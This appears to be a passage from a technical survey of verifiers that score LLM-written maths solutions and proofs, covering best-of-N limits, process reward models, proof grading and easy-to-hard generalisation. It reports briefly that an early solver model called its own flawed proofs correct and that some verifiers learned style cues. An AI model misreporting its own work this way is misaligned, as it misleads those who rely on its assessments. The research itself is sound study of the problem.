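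Shi and Jin sampled 16 solutions to each training problem and left out problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. The verifier could learn from such problems to approve solutions to easy problems and reject solutions to hard ones without checking for mistakes. Accuracy was clearly lower when they kept these problems in.

During training, accuracy at judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and the checks became longer. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was not trained for the task, reached 80.9%. Shi and Jin then sampled 64 solutions to every problem and 64 checks of every solution. Accuracy under a majority vote levelled off at about 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.0% on AIME 2025 as the number of checks grew. AIME 2025 is the fairer test because they had used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the model to keep.

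The Heimdall paper attributes the remaining errors to biases in the model that more checks can't remove. The errors were spread unevenly across problems. On one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time, Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions, or 27%, so solutions to a fairly easy problem can still be hard to verify.

### Pessimistic verification

Shi and Jin combine majority voting with best-of-N by averaging the verdicts for each final answer and subtracting a penalty when the average rests on little evidence:

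$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a}\left(r(a) - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NK)}{n_a K + 1}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of solutions, $K$ the number of checks per solution (they write $M$), $n_a$ the number of solutions that reach answer $a$, and $r(a)$ the average verdict over all the checks of those solutions. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.1 in their experiments. They call the method pessimistic verification because it treats an answer with few checks as worse than its average verdict. If $\alpha$ is zero, the method picks the answer with the best average, and if $\alpha$ is very large, it picks the most common answer.

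Suppose the solver writes 16 solutions, of which ten reach answer A and one reaches answer B. The checks approve A's solutions 90% of the time and B's every time. With one check per solution, the penalties are 0.025 for A and 0.139 for B, so A wins by 0.875 to 0.861. With 16 checks per solution and the same approval rates, the penalties fall to 0.003 and 0.033, and the rarer answer B wins by 0.967 to 0.897.

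On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 54.2% of the problems with one sample. Majority voting levelled off at 70%, while pessimistic verification reached 83.3% with 256 solutions per problem and 64 checks of each solution, or more than 16,000 checks per problem. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain over majority voting is four problems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the solver, and far fewer solutions and checks, the score was 93.0%.

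Shi and Jin also compared their rule with picking the single solution with the highest average verdict. Their rule did better when each solution got only a few checks. The gap narrowed with more checks but widened again with many solutions. They attributed this widening to pooling the evidence from solutions that reach the same answer in different ways.

Most of the gain probably comes from the verifier rather than the formula. Montgomery and colleagues applied the rule to their 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, setting $K = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ and using the classifier's score in place of the verdict. This combination solved 69.1% of AIME 2025 problems and 85.5% of AIME 2024 problems, within half a point of weighted self-consistency on both.

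Zhang and colleagues limited the advantage of popular answers in weighted self-consistency by adding only the highest scores for each answer, six on GSM8K and four on MATH. This improved results slightly.

### Scores near 0 and 1

As in the *RRC* experiments, the probability of a verdict that follows a rationale tends to be close to 0 or 1. With one check per solution, many solutions may score above 0.999, and best-of-N chooses among them by tiny differences that may mean nothing. Scores can also tie exactly. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, which is common in language models, has no value between about 0.996 and 1, so a program that stores scores in this format rounds both 0.9991 and 0.9998 to 1.

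Averaging spreads the scores out. If each check gives almost exactly 0 or 1, the average of 32 checks will fall close to one of 33 levels. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the wrong solution to the problem about editing a song scored 0.2498, almost exactly 8/32, as if eight checks had given it 1 and 24 had given it 0. A wrong solution to a problem about tennis balls scored 0.3267, or about 10.5/32, which suggests that some checks gave it intermediate scores.

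Heimdall's verdicts are 0 or 1, so ties are common when there are few checks. Shi and Jin break ties by choosing the answer whose solutions are shortest on average, because correct solutions tend to be shorter. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a finer scoring scale, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all improve a verifier, and that the improvement carries over to best-of-N on long tasks such as writing code with tools.

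Intermediate probabilities are informative when they occur. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen maths model judge 1,152 steps from solutions to MATH problems. They took one check as the verdict and sampled ten more to measure the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty computed from token probabilities flagged the model's wrong verdicts better than uncertainty computed from counts of "yes" and "no".

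They also split the uncertainty into two parts. If $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no verdict with probability $p$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $K$ checks, then

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{disagreement between checks}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{doubt within each check}}$$

Two checks with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have the same average as two checks at 0.5. Disagreement accounts for 92% of the total uncertainty in the first pair and none of it in the second. Ye and colleagues found that disagreement flagged errors almost as well as total uncertainty did. They conclude that most of the errors it caught came from gaps in the judge's knowledge rather than noisy labels.

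The signal was fairly weak, however. The best uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The judge was right on 77% of steps, but a judge that never reported an error would have been right on 89%. No measure of this kind can flag a mistake that every check misses with high confidence.

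*UniScale* (2026) examined verifier scores for 105,840 answers to 210 questions. The scores clustered at discrete values, and those for wrong answers were widely scattered rather than uniformly high. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong was 0.81, but pooling easy and hard questions probably inflates that figure. Iyengar measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found that a verifier's AUROC was 0.79 with all tasks pooled but 0.75 within tasks.

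### Choosing among a very large number of solutions

Suppose a share $p$ of the solutions to a problem are right. A share $t$ of the right ones get the top score, and so does a share $f$ of the wrong ones. With enough solutions, some are sure to tie at the top. If best-of-N picks one of these at random, the probability that it is right tends to

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, this limit is 67% when $p = 0.1$ and 27% when $p = 0.02$. Pass@N approaches 100% in both cases, so the verifier's errors cause the entire gap between these limits and 100%.

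For a finite number of solutions, Iyengar multiplies the limit by the chance that at least one solution gets the top score, which is $1-(1-s)^N$ with $s = pt+(1-p)f$. (This counts the choice as a failure if none does, which makes almost no difference here.) The results for the same $t$ and $f$, in per cent, are:

| Solutions | Pass@N, $p=0.1$ | Best-of-N, $p=0.1$ | Pass@N, $p=0.02$ | Best-of-N, $p=0.02$ |
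|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57 | 46 | 15 | 11 |
| 32 | 97 | 66 | 48 | 24 |
| 128 | 100 | 67 | 92 | 27 |

False acceptances lower the success rate only slightly when there are few solutions. Iyengar proves that they lower it by at most $Nf$ compared with a verifier that accepts the same correct solutions and no wrong ones. With $f = 0.001$ and 100 solutions, that is at most ten percentage points.

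It is easier to see what matters if the limit is written as odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

If a verifier gives the top score to half as many right solutions and half as many wrong ones, its accuracy in the long run doesn't change. To reach 90% accuracy at $p = 0.02$ with $t = 0.9$, it can give the top score to only about one in 500 wrong solutions. $t$ and $f$ are the true and false positive rates at the strictest threshold, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses verification using the same two rates.

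Extra samples raise pass@N the most on hard problems, where this limit is also lowest. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves an average of 27% of a set of 128 MATH problems with one sample. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would raise pass@N to 96%, but the measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Further growth has to come largely from problems like these, where $p$ is very small.

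Heimdall's failures fit this pattern. With 256 solutions per AIME 2025 problem, at least one solution was right for 93.3% of the problems (pass@N), three more problems than pessimistic verification solved. Four problems had one right solution among the 256. Heimdall found it for one problem and missed it for the other three, which needed spatial reasoning, a weakness of its base model. At $p = 1/256$, even a verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$ would have a limit of 26%.

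Extra checks change both $t$ and $f$. If every check gives 0 or 1, a solution gets the top average only when all $K$ checks accept it. A solution that passes a share $q$ of checks gets the top average with probability $q^K$. The next table gives the limit for $p = 0.1$ when right solutions pass 90% of checks. The middle column uses the earlier mixture of wrong solutions, in which 80% pass a fifth of checks and 20% pass 70% of them. In the last column, one wrong solution in 100 moves from the group that passes 70% of checks to a new group that passes every check.

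| Checks per solution | No solution fools every check | One wrong solution in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 66% | 61% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 28% |

In the last column, going from one check to five helps because it removes wrong solutions that are only sometimes convincing. Going from five checks to 32 hurts because nearly all the right solutions fail at least one check, while the perfectly deceptive wrong solutions pass them all. The full effect appears only with hundreds of solutions, because with 32 solutions there is only a 25% chance that any of them is perfectly deceptive.

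The example also shows that an averaged score is not a calibrated probability. A score is calibrated if 70% of the solutions that get 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other value. An average over many checks estimates how often the verifier accepts a solution. In the last column, a solution that passes all 32 checks has a score of 1 but only a 28% chance of being right.

In these examples, accuracy levels off as solutions are added and never falls. Cobbe and colleagues saw it fall beyond about 400 solutions, which can happen when the scores are finely graded. Suppose 20% of solutions get a high score and 90% of those are right, while another 0.5% get an even higher score and only 40% of those are right. The rest score lower, and 15% of them are right. With 16 solutions, best-of-N usually picks from the first group and is right 84% of the time. With 400, it usually picks from the second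 group, and accuracy falls to 47%. Iyengar proves that, in general, accuracy approaches the share of right solutions at the very top of the score range as the number of solutions grows, however good the verifier is at lower scores.

### Programs that pass their tests

The best-known warning about this ceiling concerns unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected output. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that write programs until one passes. As the verifier, they used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They ran much more thorough versions of the tests to find out which passing programs were correct.

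One faulty program, for example, was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to whole numbers. The original tests used only whole numbers, so the program passed. Running the same tests again would not reveal the mistake, because tests, like a classifier, give the same result every time.

Programs that passed were more likely to be wrong when they came from a weaker model than from a stronger one. For some weak models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote.

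Programs that passed only after many attempts were also less reliable. A simple model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows why. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard, and that the solver gets 87% of its attempts right on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests, the task is probably hard, so a program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and one that first passes on the third attempt is correct only 42% of the time.

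If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt is no longer worth making. In experiments with Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was five or fewer when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. This finding depends on counting a wrong answer as worse than no answer. Most best-of-N tests score the two the same, so further attempts can't lower expected accuracy, though they may barely raise it.

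Stroebl and colleagues argue that any verifier with false positives faces the same kind of ceiling, and the formula for the limit supports this. The height of the ceiling depends on the verifier, though. Much of the effect in their data came from tasks with poor tests. Tests that only pass or fail a program can't rank the programs that pass, but a learned verifier with graded scores might be able to.

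Iyengar's paper, from October 2026, builds on this work and repeats part of it on HumanEval, MBPP and a set of contest problems. It reports that verifiers' false positive rates rise as the solver gets stronger. Both this and the earlier, seemingly opposite finding can be true because the two papers define the false positive rate differently. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. For example, if a strong solver is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its passing programs are correct. If a weak solver is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, 81% of its passing programs are correct.

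For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar attributes the rise to a badly set threshold. Wrong solutions from a stronger solver presumably score higher, so more of them pass a fixed threshold. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer without using a threshold, so it need not have this problem.

Accuracy on a whole test set can also take a long time to reach its ceiling. It levels off quickly if the verifier accepts some wrong solutions on every problem, but if there are problems where the verifier almost never accepts a wrong solution, accuracy on those can keep rising slowly long after it has stopped rising on the rest.

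Accepted maths solutions also become less reliable as the number of attempts grows. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is $(1-p)f$ divided by the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong solutions and one solution in 32 overall, nearly a third of those it accepts are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck accepted solutions and found that the more samples it had taken to get an accepted solution, the more often that solution was wrong. LLM judges also rechecked the solutions but caught fewer of the errors, so an estimate of $f$ that relies on another language model is likely to be too low.

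## Checking each step, and checking proofs

Suppose a solver simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s. The answer is right, but the method is wrong, since crossing out the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, when the true value is about 0.38. An outcome label would mark the 16/64 solution as right, so a verifier trained on such labels can learn to accept crossing out digits. A process label would mark that step as wrong.

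Process labels vary in meaning. Some annotators mark only the steps that contain a mistake, while others also mark every later step that depends on it. A cheaper method replaces annotators with a solver, which finishes the solution many times from a given step. The step's label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, point out that such a label measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In the example, crossing out the 6s already gives 1/4, so nearly every continuation would end in the right answer and the bad step would get a label close to 1.

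### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so a verifier that scores each step has to combine the step scores. Multiplying them treats each score as the probability that its step is right. Ten steps at 0.95 each then give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so longer solutions score lower even when their individual steps score just as high. Taking the lowest score avoids this but ignores how many doubtful steps there are. Using the last step's score makes sense if the verifier has learned to mark a step wrong whenever an earlier one is wrong.

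Accepting a solution only if every step passes risks rejecting correct solutions, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, rejects about 40% of correct ten-step solutions. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When the model judged each proof step by step instead of as a whole, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs that it accepted fell from 79% to 36%.

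A rationale verifier has another option. It can check every step in writing and then give a single verdict on the whole solution.

### ThinkPRM

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier of this kind, called ThinkPRM, in *Process Reward Models That Think*. (A process reward model, or PRM, is a verifier that scores steps.) They started from four models that already reason at length before answering: versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B-Preview.

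QwQ also wrote the training rationales. It checked solutions from PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels that OpenAI collected in 2023. Khalifa and colleagues kept a rationale only if its mark on every step matched the human label and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 rationales, which contained about 8,000 step labels. About half of the rationales were for wrong solutions. Fine-tuning the largest model took four and a half hours on one GPU.

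ThinkPRM scores a solution much as Zhang and colleagues' rationale verifier does, but divides the probability of "yes" by the total probability of "yes" and "no".

Matching every step label by luck is much harder than matching one verdict. A model that marked eight steps at random would match all eight labels once in 256 tries. A model that approved every step would still pass the filter on right solutions, since 92% of the labels were "correct", but it would fail on wrong solutions.

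To test the value of this filter, Khalifa and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on 65,000 rationales that matched all the step labels, and another on 128,000 whose final verdict matched the outcome. The second did substantially worse in guided search, despite having nearly twice the data. In guided search, the solver writes several candidates for its next step, the verifier scores them, and the solver continues from the best. This method relies on scores for unfinished solutions, so the result may exaggerate how much step labels help best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues also filtered by verdict, but their reference solutions and majority rule removed some of the bad rationales that a plain outcome filter would have kept.

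### ThinkPRM against a classifier and a judge

For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained a classifier from the same base model on all of PRM800K, which has 712,000 step labels from 98,000 solutions. The classifier learned to predict "+" or "-" after each step, and they used its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. Predicting one of two tokens without a rationale amounts to classification, as the algebra for the direct generative verifier showed.

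ThinkPRM used only about 1% as many labels as the classifier, but it also learned from around a million tokens of explanation, in 1,000 rationales generated by a 32-billion-parameter model. It could also use the reasoning skill its base model already had, while the classifier had to score each step in a single pass. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Khalifa and colleagues don't describe a search over learning rates for the classifier, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

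ProcessBench, one of Khalifa and colleagues' main tests, contains 3,400 maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. They used its two hardest parts, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which have 1,000 solutions to competition problems each. The table gives each base model's F1 scores as an untrained judge and after training as ThinkPRM. Random guessing scores 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH.

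| Base model | OlympiadBench, judge | OlympiadBench, ThinkPRM | Omni-MATH, judge | Omni-MATH, ThinkPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 55.5 | 73.2 |

Much of the improvement came from getting the models to give a readable verdict. The smallest judge failed to give one on more than half of the solutions, often because it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens or tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. After training, it failed about 2% of the time. The prompt also lowered the judges' scores. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the 14-billion-parameter judge for the first wrong step as well as a verdict, its scores rose to 77.7 and 76.6, which cut ThinkPRM's lead from 15 and 18 points to about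 10 and 9.

ThinkPRM beat the classifiers on ProcessBench by up to 8 points. In choosing among Qwen2.5-14B's answers on MATH, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM did at least as well as the classifier at every number of samples. It also beat the classifier on AIME 2024. In guided search on MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat its classifier by about 5 points.

These selection tests were small, with 100 MATH problems and the 30 problems of AIME. Most of them also used weighted self-consistency, where the result depends heavily on how many solutions reach each answer, so they measure the verifier less directly than best-of-N would. The AIME test instead picked the highest-scoring solution, which worked better there for every verifier. Montgomery and colleagues found the opposite on AIME with a much stronger solver. Khalifa and colleagues' solver, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, presumably got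 most AIME problems wrong most of the time, which makes votes unhelpful.

The two verifiers differed more outside maths, although both had trained only on maths. On 86 physics questions from GPQA, the classifier's results dropped sharply at 32 samples, and ThinkPRM finished 8% ahead, or about seven questions. On 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, ThinkPRM led by 4.5%, or about nine problems. Part of the difference may come from how much each model trained on maths. When Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 rationales instead of 1,000, it improved on MATH but got somewhat worse outside maths. The classifier had trained on 98,000 maths solutions.

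ThinkPRM's advantage was mostly on harder problems. On MATH, which grades problems from 1 to 5, the gain came at levels 3 to 5. Khalifa and colleagues split the GPQA physics problems into four groups by how often the solver was right, and the gain came in the three harder groups. This fits the idea that checking a hard solution takes more steps than a single pass allows. But the groups averaged only about 20 problems each, and any verifier has little left to improve on easy problems.

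### More checks or longer checks

A reasoning model can use extra computation for several separate checks or for one longer check. To lengthen a check, Khalifa and colleagues let ThinkPRM finish and then added a phrase such as "Let's verify again", which made it go back over its work. They used up to four rounds and changed the phrase each time, because repeating a phrase made the model repeat itself.

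With the same number of tokens, two or four separate checks did slightly better than two or four rounds of rechecking. Using four checks instead of one raised guided-search accuracy by more than 5 points with the smaller ThinkPRM, but with the larger ThinkPRM, eight checks were barely better than four. Longer checks also helped ThinkPRM, bringing it to 15 points above the classifier on 200 Omni-MATH solutions, while the untrained judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens.

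A possible weakness of longer checks is that the model rereads its own earlier verdicts. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that ThinkPRM was more likely to mark later steps wrong once it had marked one wrong. That is reasonable if the first mark is right, but a mistaken one can lead the model to reject a correct solution. Separate checks each start without the others' verdicts, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest. They also help with the other limitation Khalifa and colleagues report, the familiar clustering of scores near 0 and 1.

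### Grading proofs

A proof problem usually states the conclusion, so every attempt ends in the "right answer". A program therefore can't label attempts as correct or incorrect by checking their final answers, or label steps by how often continuations from them reach the right answer. Training has to start from someone's judgement of the argument itself.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. They then used GRPO to train a verifier to list a proof's problems and give a grade $s'$. If $s$ is the mathematician's grade, the reward was

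$$R = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Like other rewards based only on the verdict, this one gives a correct verdict full credit even if the explanation is bad. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians also grade the verifier's criticisms, then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct verdict supported by an invented mistake could receive no reward.

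The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so part of the rise may reflect criticisms that this model happens to score highly. Since the grades didn't get more accurate, the change would do little for best-of-N, which uses only the grade. Better criticisms matter when a solver uses them to revise a proof.

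Meta-verification also let Shao and colleagues label new proofs automatically. If one check finds a subtle flaw 10% of the time, at least one of 64 independent checks finds it 99.9% of the time. But if each check wrongly reports a flaw in a correct proof 2% of the time, only 27% of correct proofs pass all 64 checks. The meta-verifier therefore reviews each reported flaw several times. If it confirms enough of the reports that gave the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If it confirms no reports at all, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are dropped from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely.

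Shao and colleagues then trained a solver with the verifier's grades as its reward. When they asked an early version to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to say the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the self-assessment. A solver that writes a worthless proof can still get 0.24 for identifying the flaws, but gets nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

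### Right verdicts on proofs for wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a verifier gives the right verdict on a proof but a bad explanation. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Another model then compared each verifier's critique with the experts' notes, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. The table shows percentages for LLM judges from the first half of 2026.

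| Judge | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected with a sound critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 |

Most of the judges' mistakes were accepting wrong proofs. When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its critique missed or misdescribed the real error about a quarter of the time. Kong and colleagues deliberately chose hard proofs, favouring ones on which repeated checks by Intern-S2 disagreed, so these judges would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

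They also trained their own verifier from Intern-S2 on about 2,000 proofs with expert notes, rewarding critiques that agreed with the notes. Most of these proofs were wrong, so to balance the data they had models repair some of them using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong judges accepted.

Their system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. They call this pessimistic verification, the name Shi and Jin use for their penalty on answers with few checks. This rule rejects some correct proofs. If a correct proof has a 95% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it passes all eight only 66% of the time. On proofs held out from training, the system scored an F1 of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5's score.

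### Labels from a proof checker

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids slow expert grading by using Lean, a formal language with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. A Claude model wrote each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean. If Lean rejected a step, that step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". A second model removed cases where the error was only in the Lean code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

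The "incorrect" labels are noisy. In a blind audit, another model checked 30 rejected steps from each of the two largest categories of mathematical error and classified 13 of the 30 as sound in each category. Sound mathematics can still fail in Lean for formal reasons that the second model did not detect.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out its reasoning, label every step and give a verdict. For a proof with an error, the reward was

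$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and $V$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. Approving every step earns nothing, and rejecting every step earns only 0.3 if the proof contains some correct steps. If two of six steps are wrong and the verifier catches one of them, it earns 0.65.

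They trained a second verifier with the same recipe on PRM800K, whose human labels cover short solutions with final answers. The Lean-trained verifier did better on competition proofs that people had graded, with a balanced accuracy of 66.4% against 57.0% (chance is 50%). On ProcessBench, where the solutions resemble those in PRM800K, it scored 8 points lower than the second verifier. The advantage on proofs may therefore come from training on proofs as much as from Lean's labels. Training the same model only to solve maths problems didn't help it check proofs, although the share of its answers that were correct rose from 30.0% to 47.5%.

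### Picking one proof out of many

Better grading led to only slightly better selection in these experiments. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sampled 16 proofs for each of 30 Olympiad-level problems and used a verifier to choose one per problem. Random choice picked a correct proof 32.4% of the time, the PRM800K verifier 33.2%, and the Lean-trained verifier 35.9%. The selection rule was crude because each verifier gave only one yes-or-no verdict per proof, and the researchers picked at random among the accepted ones. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all proofs, though only 30% were right, so it hardly narrowed the choice. Averaging many verdicts per proof would also have ranked the accepted proofs.

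Mahdavi and colleagues averaged many checks by LLM judges. Selection improved up to about 32 checks per proof and then levelled off. They also showed a judge two proofs at once and asked which was better. They chose the proof that won the most comparisons, which takes 120 comparisons to cover every pair among 16 proofs. Neither method was consistently better across two judges and two sets of problems, one of 60 and one of 29. Giving the judge a reference proof didn't improve selection.

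For large numbers of proofs, they combined the two methods, using a knockout tournament to reduce the field and repeated checks to choose among the survivors. Going from 256 proofs to 16 takes 240 comparisons, and checking each survivor 32 times takes 512 more calls to the model. Checking all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 calls. On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, at the limit of what the solver could do, the combined method chose a correct proof in half of the runs, while a simpler baseline never did.

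Shao and colleagues report the strongest results, from a search that combined selection with revision. For each problem, their model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks. According to expert graders, the final proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed every check, so the checks were evidently informative. But these results don't measure how much selection contributed, because revision also improved the proofs.

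Mahdavi and colleagues give a reason for caution about hard problems. They had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs, all wrong, of two especially difficult Olympiad problems, and it accepted seven. Taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. If one proof in 100 were correct, and a judge accepted every correct proof and seven in 48 wrong ones, only about 6% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

### Classifiers on proofs

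A classifier can do surprisingly well at grading proofs without checking them. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small network on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It correctly judged 75.3% of proofs on the Open Proof Corpus, a set of human-graded proofs, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a rule based on whether the problem contained the word "triangle" and whether the text contained a line of dashes got 65.1%. Models often failed at geometry, and the OpenAI models that wrote more of the correct proofs often separated sections with dashes.

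Such cues are of little use in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same problem and often come from the same solver. The closest comparison on this dataset is an 8-billion-parameter verifier that was trained with reinforcement learning on the corpus's training proofs and reached 83.8%. It was more than ten times the size of the embedding model, so we can't tell how much of the 8.5-point difference comes from writing.

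Generative verifiers can also rely on style. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on the same corpus. Training raised its precision (the share of accepted proofs that were correct) from 23% to 54% on a different set of proofs. On a set of solutions to hard problems with numerical answers, half of them correct, precision barely changed (60% to 63%), and the model accepted far fewer correct solutions. They suspect that it had mostly learned to spot proofs with missing justifications, without getting better at the mathematics.

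*Hard2Verify* tests ready-made classifiers and LLM judges on the same 200 solutions, which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps, and a solution counts as right only if every step is right. Each score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a verifier that approves everything gets zero.

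| Verifier | Type | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Judge | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Classifier | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Judge | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Classifier | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Judge | 44.2 | 16.0 |

The larger classifier scored 37.3 here, down from 78.3 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench. Yet both classifiers clearly beat the judges of the same size from the same model family. The judges that did better on whole solutions were newer models that reason at length, so the table doesn't separate the effect of writing from that of a stronger base model. Pandit and colleagues turned the classifiers' scores into labels with a fixed threshold, so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would rank proofs.

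None of these studies trains a classifier and a rationale verifier from the same model on the same labelled proofs and then compares how well they select answers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues are releasing their labelled steps, which could be used for such a test because a classifier could learn from them directly.

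## Verifying problems harder than those trained on

A verifier learns from labelled solutions, and labels are easiest to get for problems that people or programs can already mark. It would be most useful on harder problems, where labels are scarce and the solver is usually wrong. Easy-to-hard generalisation is a verifier's accuracy on problems harder than any it was trained on. Papers often treat it as one thing, but a test can differ from the training data in at least four ways:

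- The inputs get longer while each step stays the same, as when a list grows from four words to six.
- The problems get harder within the same subject.
- The subject changes, for example from maths to physics or programming.
- The solver gets stronger, so its remaining mistakes are subtler even on the same problems.

MATH problems are harder than GSM8K problems, have longer solutions, and cover new topics such as vectors and logarithms.

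### Longer inputs

The string tasks isolate the effect of length, because Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on lists of two to four words and tested them on lists of five or six. On the longer lists, the rationale verifier scored about eight points higher than the classifier.

Written checks suit problems harder than those in training. In the last-letter task, a six-word list needs seven questions (one about length and one per word), compared with at most five in training, but each question has a form that appeared in training. If the verifier has an independent 1% chance of getting each question wrong, a right answer passes the whole check 95% of the time with four words and 93% with six. An answer with one wrong letter passes about 1% of the time at both lengths.

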